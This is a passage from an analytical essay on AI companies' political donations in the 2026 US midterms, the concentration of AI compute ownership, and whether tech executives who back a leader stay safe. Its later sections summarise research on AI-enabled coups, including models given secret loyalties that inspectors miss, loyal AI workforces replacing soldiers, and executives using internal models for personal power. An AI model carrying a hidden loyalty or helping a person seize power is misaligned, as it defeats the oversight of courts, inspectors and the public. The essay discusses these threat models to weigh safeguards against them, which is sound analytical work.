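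He has an obvious interest in saying this, but Hashim, who has no such interest and expects much tougher AI laws, broadly agrees. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton also names prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as the main causes, though he considers anger at the alliance with big technology companies another powerful one.

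Judging roughly from Gage's list of results, a candidate's party predicted the outcome much better than the backers' views on AI did. If AI policy had decided these races, candidates backed by groups that want stricter rules should have done well in both parties. The network that Anthropic helped fund backed four Democrats on the list, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the AI industry's network beat the Republican backed by Anthropic's.

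The populist groups' perfect record is less impressive for the same reason. They claimed 11 wins out of 11 against the candidates they attacked, but two groups both counted Husted, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom critics considered too friendly to the industry. He lost to a more progressive candidate, which a national swing against Trump can't explain.

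The strongest claims for a backlash come from *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organisers at the campaign group Make the Road Action. They report that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives. This is striking because incumbents in Congress usually win. But donors give most to incumbents in close races, many of whom were Republicans this year, so they may have lost for other reasons. The organisers also found that 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania, including in towns that had swung to Trump, were worried about data centres. They were campaigning there at the time, so their survey is weaker evidence than an independent poll.

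AI probably made a bad year somewhat worse for Republicans and may have decided a few close races. Politicians may still act as if it had mattered more. According to the organisers, Leading the Future cut back its campaign in the last weeks for fear that its support would hurt the candidates it was trying to help. Donors lose influence when candidates fear their support, even if that support never causes a candidate to lose.

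### Republicans look for someone to blame

Some Republicans quickly blamed the alliance. Brendan Steinhauser, a party strategist and another former Tea Party activist, told Miller and Morris that Republicans should send the tech billionaires back to Silicon Valley. He wanted the party to distance itself from Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser. Kremer said the party had gambled on money from the big AI companies and ignored its own voters. Laura Loomer, who had fought the industry over visas in 2024, predicted that the billionaires would go back to supporting the left, and reminded her followers that Meta had once banned Trump.

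None of these three decides whom the president invites to dinner, and a losing party looks for someone to blame. But Republicans in Congress are under pressure to support tougher AI laws before the 2028 elections. If they do, the executives will have only Trump to protect them, and he can't run again.

Miller and Morris also reported that Democrats want, starting in January 2027, to make technology executives testify under oath and to investigate Musk and others who do business with the federal government. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further and called for a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

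Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats with 56 seats would have to win over four Republicans. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding him would take 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. On Hashim's projections, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing and may decide that his advisers misled him.

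State governments can act sooner. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Texas has about a quarter of the data centre capacity planned in the United States, and a moratorium could block a supercomputer that Musk wants to build near Brownsville. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned American data centre expansion. Musk, who owns rockets that could be used to launch data centres, remarked that putting them in space was "looking pretty appealing right now", but this could not be done before Hinojosa takes office.

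### A revolt among the staff

Some of the opposition came from inside the companies. After colleagues objected, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he would not give Leading the Future the second $25 million he had promised. Employees of AI companies also helped fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that campaigned against the industry's allies. Staff at SpaceX or Tesla could do little to stop Musk from spending his own money, but Brockman had more reason to listen to his staff because AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job.

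Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report of 9 November that Trump's tech allies faced a revolt within their own industry and that some of its leaders were planning a dramatic change of strategy. Several companies had begun to change before the vote. Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats. Brian Rice, a Democratic lobbyist at Meta, has a larger role now that Joel Kaplan, a Republican, has left, though Kaplan's Republican deputy is staying for now.

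A Meta executive told Miller and Morris that the company always hedges its bets. Another executive, at a large listed company, expects voters to turn against the Democrats within two years and plans to support both sides. This approach resembles the flexibility that Markus and Charnysh found among Ukrainian tycoons who kept their fortunes. Such flexibility is easier for a company with a lobbying department than for Musk, who personally backed one party with nearly half a billion dollars.

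The new friendliness may not persuade many Democrats. AI companies have talked about calling data centres "compute campuses" and have offered to fund schools and invest in power supplies. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, doubts the companies understand how much Congress distrusts them, and thinks any bill they propose will be suspect because it comes from them. Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in the House, wants Democrats to hold the AI billionaires to account instead of accepting their donations.

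### Regulation or revenge

So far, the technology donors have lost an election and some influence, and they face more regulation. These are ordinary risks of giving money to politicians in a democracy, and no donor could reasonably expect to be safe from them. They are far less severe than what happened to Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

One way to tell regulation from persecution is to check whether a measure would also hurt the other side's donors. By that test, a moratorium on data centres and Ansari's proposed halt to advanced AI might be unwise, but they would not be revenge on Trump's allies. The moratorium would hurt both Musk and Anthropic, which spent $40 million on the side that mostly won. The halt would hurt Anthropic more than Musk, because Anthropic has no rockets or cars to sell.

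Congressional hearings are less clear-cut. Congress would have good reason to examine Musk's federal contracts and his work at DOGE even if he had never donated to anyone. The inquiries would look more like persecution if Democrats called only Republican donors to testify, ignored similar contracts held by their own supporters, or pressed officials to cancel SpaceX's work because Musk had paid for Paxton's campaign. Trump made a similar threat against Musk's contracts during their quarrel.

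Congress can embarrass a contractor and cut a programme's budget, but the executive branch awards and cancels contracts, and Trump will run it for two more years. His backers have therefore not yet lost influence along with him. A Democrat who wins the presidency in 2028 will control Musk's contracts and launch licences, and will be able to use the supply chain laws that Pete Hegseth used against Anthropic.

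## How control of AI infrastructure changes the bargain

Unlike the steelmakers and oil magnates who backed earlier leaders, some technology executives control AI infrastructure, the chips, data centres, electricity supply, cloud services and leading models on which everyone else's use of AI depends. This could make them safer than other backers, because governments can't easily do without them. It could also put them in more danger, because governments will want that infrastructure, and because AI may eventually do the work that leaders now need people like them to do.

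### Who owns the machines

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Heads or founders of Google, Meta and Amazon attended Trump's inauguration, and the next day Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data centre project with OpenAI.

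Companies don't publish lists of their chips, so these figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws mainly on chipmakers' reported revenue, analysts' estimates and news reports. It leaves out chips that smugglers bring into China, and it counts a chip when the maker delivers it, which can be months before anyone switches it on. The count stops at the end of 2025 because the 2026 figures were not yet final.

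Nvidia's chips provide most of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan.

More recent figures cover cloud services, the computing power that companies rent to others for ordinary business as well as AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) put the market at $168 billion in the third quarter. Google's share had risen by three percentage points in a year and Amazon's had fallen by three, while Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

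Two of the companies that make the leading models rent nearly all their computers. The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Likely range | Who owns most of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
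| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, that total is about 20 million, so the five used a little under a third of it. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the computing power in operation, and that the five probably used less than half. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

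A president can indirectly hurt an AI developer that rents its computing power by pressuring the companies it rents from. If he wanted to damage Anthropic, he could pressure Amazon and Google, which both want federal contracts and permits. Musk's SpaceX now also rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

### What governments can do to the owners

Export controls are the tool Trump has used most openly. He has applied them to Nvidia's chips and to two of Anthropic's models, so a government can close foreign markets to makers of both hardware and software.

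A data centre also needs land, water, a grid connection and often an air quality permit for its generators. State and local officials control many of these, so an ally of the president can still face a hostile governor, as Musk may in Texas. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI was running gas turbines for its data centre before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. No single politician can easily shut down the whole industry, but its owners need the cooperation of more officials.

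The government is also a customer, and its designation of Anthropic frightened private customers too. An owner can therefore lose far more than his federal contracts are worth.

In 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order AI developers to report their largest training runs. Andreessen and Horowitz opposed the executive order that contained this requirement. Trump revoked the order, but the Act stayed in force, so backers who helped replace Biden did not remove the power that had worried them. Pete Hegseth later threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

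A government also has physical control over the land where a data centre stands. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so because Congress had never given it to him, and the owners got their mills back. A data centre's owner would have much the same legal case today. But the government held the mills until the ruling, and the owners' protection depended on Truman obeying the court.

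### Why a data centre can't leave

A data centre has to stay where it is, whereas money can leave a country in seconds and software can follow soon after. If a model's files total two terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send them abroad in under half an hour. A data centre's owner could ship the chips out, but would need an export licence, a new building and an enormous supply of electricity. OpenAI's computers used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million American homes. Few countries have that much to spare, and any that did would have leverage over the company that moved there.

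This also limits the value of moving the software. A founder who escapes with a copy of his model can't serve many customers until he finds computers to run it on, and five American companies own most of them.

An owner can spread the risk by building in several countries from the start. OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but American export rules apply to the chips there too. The government also has power over infrastructure in orbit. SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it.

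Markus and Charnysh found that easily moved assets did not help Ukrainian tycoons keep their fortunes, so being unable to move a data centre may not matter much. But those tycoons could change parties and wait for the next election, and a data centre owner could do neither under a leader who no longer loses elections.

### The argument that AI gives its owners leverage

On the optimistic view, armies, intelligence agencies and much of the economy will come to depend on AI. Only a few companies can supply the best AI, and a new competitor would need years to catch up. A leader who attacks one of these companies weakens his own government, so the company's owner can refuse some demands or ask for more in return.

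This argument has some support. SpaceX kept its contracts after Musk quarreled with Trump, and federal agencies reportedly adopted Anthropic's Mythos model while the company's lawsuits were under way.

But an owner's leverage depends on how much better his product is than the next best one. Suppose a government gets $10 billion worth of benefit a year from one company's model and would get $8 billion from a competitor's. Switching would cost it only $2 billion a year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make leading models and have computing power on a similar scale, so the difference between them is probably small for many jobs. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon suggests this too.

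The large cloud companies are harder to replace. Google has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and no competitor has enough idle capacity to replace it. But a government that wanted to control Google would want its engineers to keep working under someone more obedient, so the company's importance doesn't necessarily protect the person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg is safer than Sundar Pichai from a demand to resign like the one Trump made of Intel's Lip-Bu Tan, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, while Pichai is a hired manager at Google.

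### The argument that backers are building their replacements

The pessimistic argument starts with a leader's dependence on soldiers and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that a government can't antagonise them too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. The paper argues that AI could weaken both checks by automating much of the security forces' work. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they have any effect.

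*Liberty by Design*, by the programmer Fisher (2025), extends the point to civilian institutions. Companies and ministries fail if enough of their staff leave, and employees who receive an illegal order may refuse it or tell the public. Fisher argues that once AI does the employees' work, power may rest with the leaders of these institutions alone.

Soldiers' refusals to obey orders have sometimes decided who governs a country. In August 1991, a special forces unit of the Soviet KGB refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup collapsed. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused in May 1989 to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, the army replaced him, and other soldiers fired on the crowds. Fisher's claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians is therefore too optimistic, though a leader still takes a risk whenever he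 gives such an order to human soldiers.

A leader who could rely on machines could share less with his supporters. In Myerson's example, the ruler had to pay 75 of his 90 a year to 30 captains. If machines could fight his battles for 15 a year, he would keep 75, and no captains would be left to remove him when he broke his word.

At first, this would benefit the technology executives, because a leader who needed fewer soldiers and officials would depend more on the people who supplied and maintained his AI. But AI can also do the suppliers' work. Fisher wrote in 2025 that AI already produced more than 80 percent of his code. When Truman seized the steel mills, his government told the companies' own presidents to keep running them, because it had nobody better. A future leader might seize an AI company and have its models do much of the managing, maintenance and research. He could then remove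 the executives without losing much.

The executives' employees would lose their influence earlier. Once AI can do the employees' research, an executive can ignore objections like the ones OpenAI's staff made to Greg Brockman's donations. A president who wants the company to build something its staff would refuse to build can ignore them too. But an executive who automates his staff would also have fewer people to defend him.

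The optimistic and pessimistic arguments may both be right, at different times. An executive's bargaining power could rise while the government is becoming dependent on AI, then fall once AI can maintain itself. This would make the commitment problem much worse, because the leader would make his most generous promises just before he stopped needing to keep them. Nobody knows how long the executive's advantage would last. Data centres and chip factories still need electricians, builders and technicians, so AI would need capable robots as well as software to maintain itself.

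### Using AI to seize power

Researchers call it power concentration when a small group gains so much economic, political or military power that others can no longer check it. The best-known study of how AI might cause this suddenly is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The possible coup leaders they consider are heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

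Davidson and his colleagues identify three risk factors. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who builds AI could give it a secret loyalty that customers and inspectors fail to notice. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities, such as planning or weapons design, that nobody else can match.

The danger of a loyal AI workforce comes mainly from heads of state. An executive who supplies one helps the leader govern without other supporters, which leaves the executive with no allies in the army or the civil service to protect him. He also becomes a suspect if he could have made the leader's AI systems secretly loyal to himself. A cautious leader would then want to control the company, inspect its models and perhaps get rid of the one man who knows how they work. The Pentagon's lawyers raised a mild version of this suspicion about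 Claude.

A company leader could use secret loyalties or exclusive access himself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use AI systems internally, gives a hypothetical example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to pursue personal objectives. Such an executive would threaten everyone else, including the president and the heads of rival companies. Executives with no such ambitions could also suffer, because a government that feared one company might seize power could take control of all the companies to prevent it.

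An executive and a president might also seize power together. This should worry an allied executive most, because once the courts and Congress no longer matter, nothing can hold either man to their agreement. In the three-party example from Acemoglu and his colleagues, fear of being expelled next kept the weaker partner out of any such pair. But here the president would have the army and the executive might control access to the AI systems, so each could think he was the stronger partner.

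None of this has happened. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI that could do the work of officials, soldiers and researchers with little supervision. They explain how such AI might make it easier to seize power, but they do not show how likely a seizure is.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

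For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a risk would probably do substantial harm but might turn out much worse could put 60 points on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

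Experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5 on average, just behind the three highest risks, which all scored 3.49. They estimated an 18 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were, and an 11 percent chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. They expected the same precautions to reduce the danger from competition between AI developers much more, from about 17 percent to 7. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to benefit from it.

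When the experts could choose from the whole list, 23.5 percent put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

An 18 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is alarming, but it covers more than the risk of a coup. The experts were also rating the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 25 percent. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who study a danger often think it more likely than general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the figures as summaries of the experts' beliefs.

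The experts also rated AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Companies that provide computing power and data were the least vulnerable group across most of the 24 risks, typically scoring 2 out of 5. AI developers usually scored 3 or 4, partly because they face lawsuits and regulation. The infrastructure companies' low scores seem to favour the optimistic view of their owners' position, but the experts were considering how much harm AI would do to these companies, not whether a president might take one over.

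### Rivals, slow armies and missing steps

One objection is that too many companies have good AI for anyone to monopolise it. The five largest owners of computing power compete fiercely, and their 71 percent share would be much more worrying if one person controlled it. Companies such as China's DeepSeek also publish open models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. A leader who took over one American company would still face the others, and a citizen or court could use a model the leader didn't control.

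Competition between suppliers doesn't stop a government from misusing AI, however. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, including American licence plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found that systems split among many organisations could help authoritarian practices as much as centralised ones, because responsibility was so widely shared that nobody had to answer for abuses. They chose systems used for surveillance, policing or similar purposes, so the comparison can't show how often AI has this effect, but it suggests that a leader could assemble what he needs from several obedient suppliers.

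An executive also has less bargaining power when more companies can provide a good model. An executive who hopes that the government can't replace him should therefore want fewer competitors, even though voters who fear concentrated power should want more of them.

Other critics doubt that institutions will change quickly enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Consistent with this, the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using one company's models, although several competitors were ready to take over. Replacing soldiers and commanders would surely take much longer than replacing software.

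Slow change gives backers time to notice the danger, but a leader can make himself safer from the army without automating all of it. He might start by automating surveillance, his own security and the units most likely to refuse an order. Backers might also ignore a slow change, because each new contract would look like ordinary business. Slow change is therefore a good reason to doubt that executives will become dispensable within a few years, but a weaker reason to think they never will.

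A harder objection to answer is that concentrated ownership doesn't amount to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. People can hand over important decisions to AI and still keep the ability to overrule it, replace it or take those decisions back.

Five things would have to happen for today's data centres to lead to the executives' ruin. AI would have to become capable enough to replace most of a leader's supporters, the leader would have to gain control of it, and it would have to carry out his illegal orders. Soldiers, courts and voters would have to fail to stop him, and he would then have to turn on the executives. If each step had a 70 percent chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. With 50 percent at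 each step, it would be about 3 percent. The true figure could be higher because the steps aren't independent, and a leader who has succeeded at several is more likely to succeed at the next. Still, the estimates of who owns the chips aren't evidence for any of the later steps.

### Safeguards, and whether they protect executives

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one company's model would then give its maker much less power. This protects executives from an ambitious rival, and it makes each company less tempting to seize, because a leader who took one would not control the others. But it also makes each supplier easier to drop, so an executive who supports this safeguard gives up some leverage to prevent anyone, including the president, from controlling everything.

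In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. Spreading the data centres would help protect their owners, because a president who seized a company's American sites could not simply send police to the ones in France or Japan, and the company could keep serving customers from there. The company would have to obey more governments, though, and American officials would still control the export of many of the chips.

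Companies could also publish rules on whose instructions their models follow. A model might follow lawful instructions from a president or a chief executive but refuse to help either of them rig an election or use the army against Congress. These refusals would partly replace those of human soldiers and officials, whose reluctance makes them hard to misuse. The executive would benefit because the political leader would still need other people's consent, but the executive would also lose the ability to use the model for his own power grab.

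The hard part is deciding who writes the rules, which was also the main issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Congress would be a better choice than a company or a defense secretary. Outside inspectors would also have to test whether the models follow the published rules, since a secret loyalty would not appear in the rules themselves. Executives have a selfish reason to accept these inspections, because an independent test might be the only way for an honest supplier to convince a nervous president that its models have no secret loyalty.

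Courts and legislatures protect executives most directly, because they enforce contracts and property rights. But they are slow, and an administration that uses AI could act far faster than judges or congressional staff could review its decisions. Fisher proposes giving courts and legislatures their own AI to help them keep up, with people still in charge. A judge who relies on one company's model would have reason to distrust it when that company, or its most important government customer, came before the court. The courts would need models from more than one supplier, or an open model running on computers that neither the president nor a technology executive could switch off.
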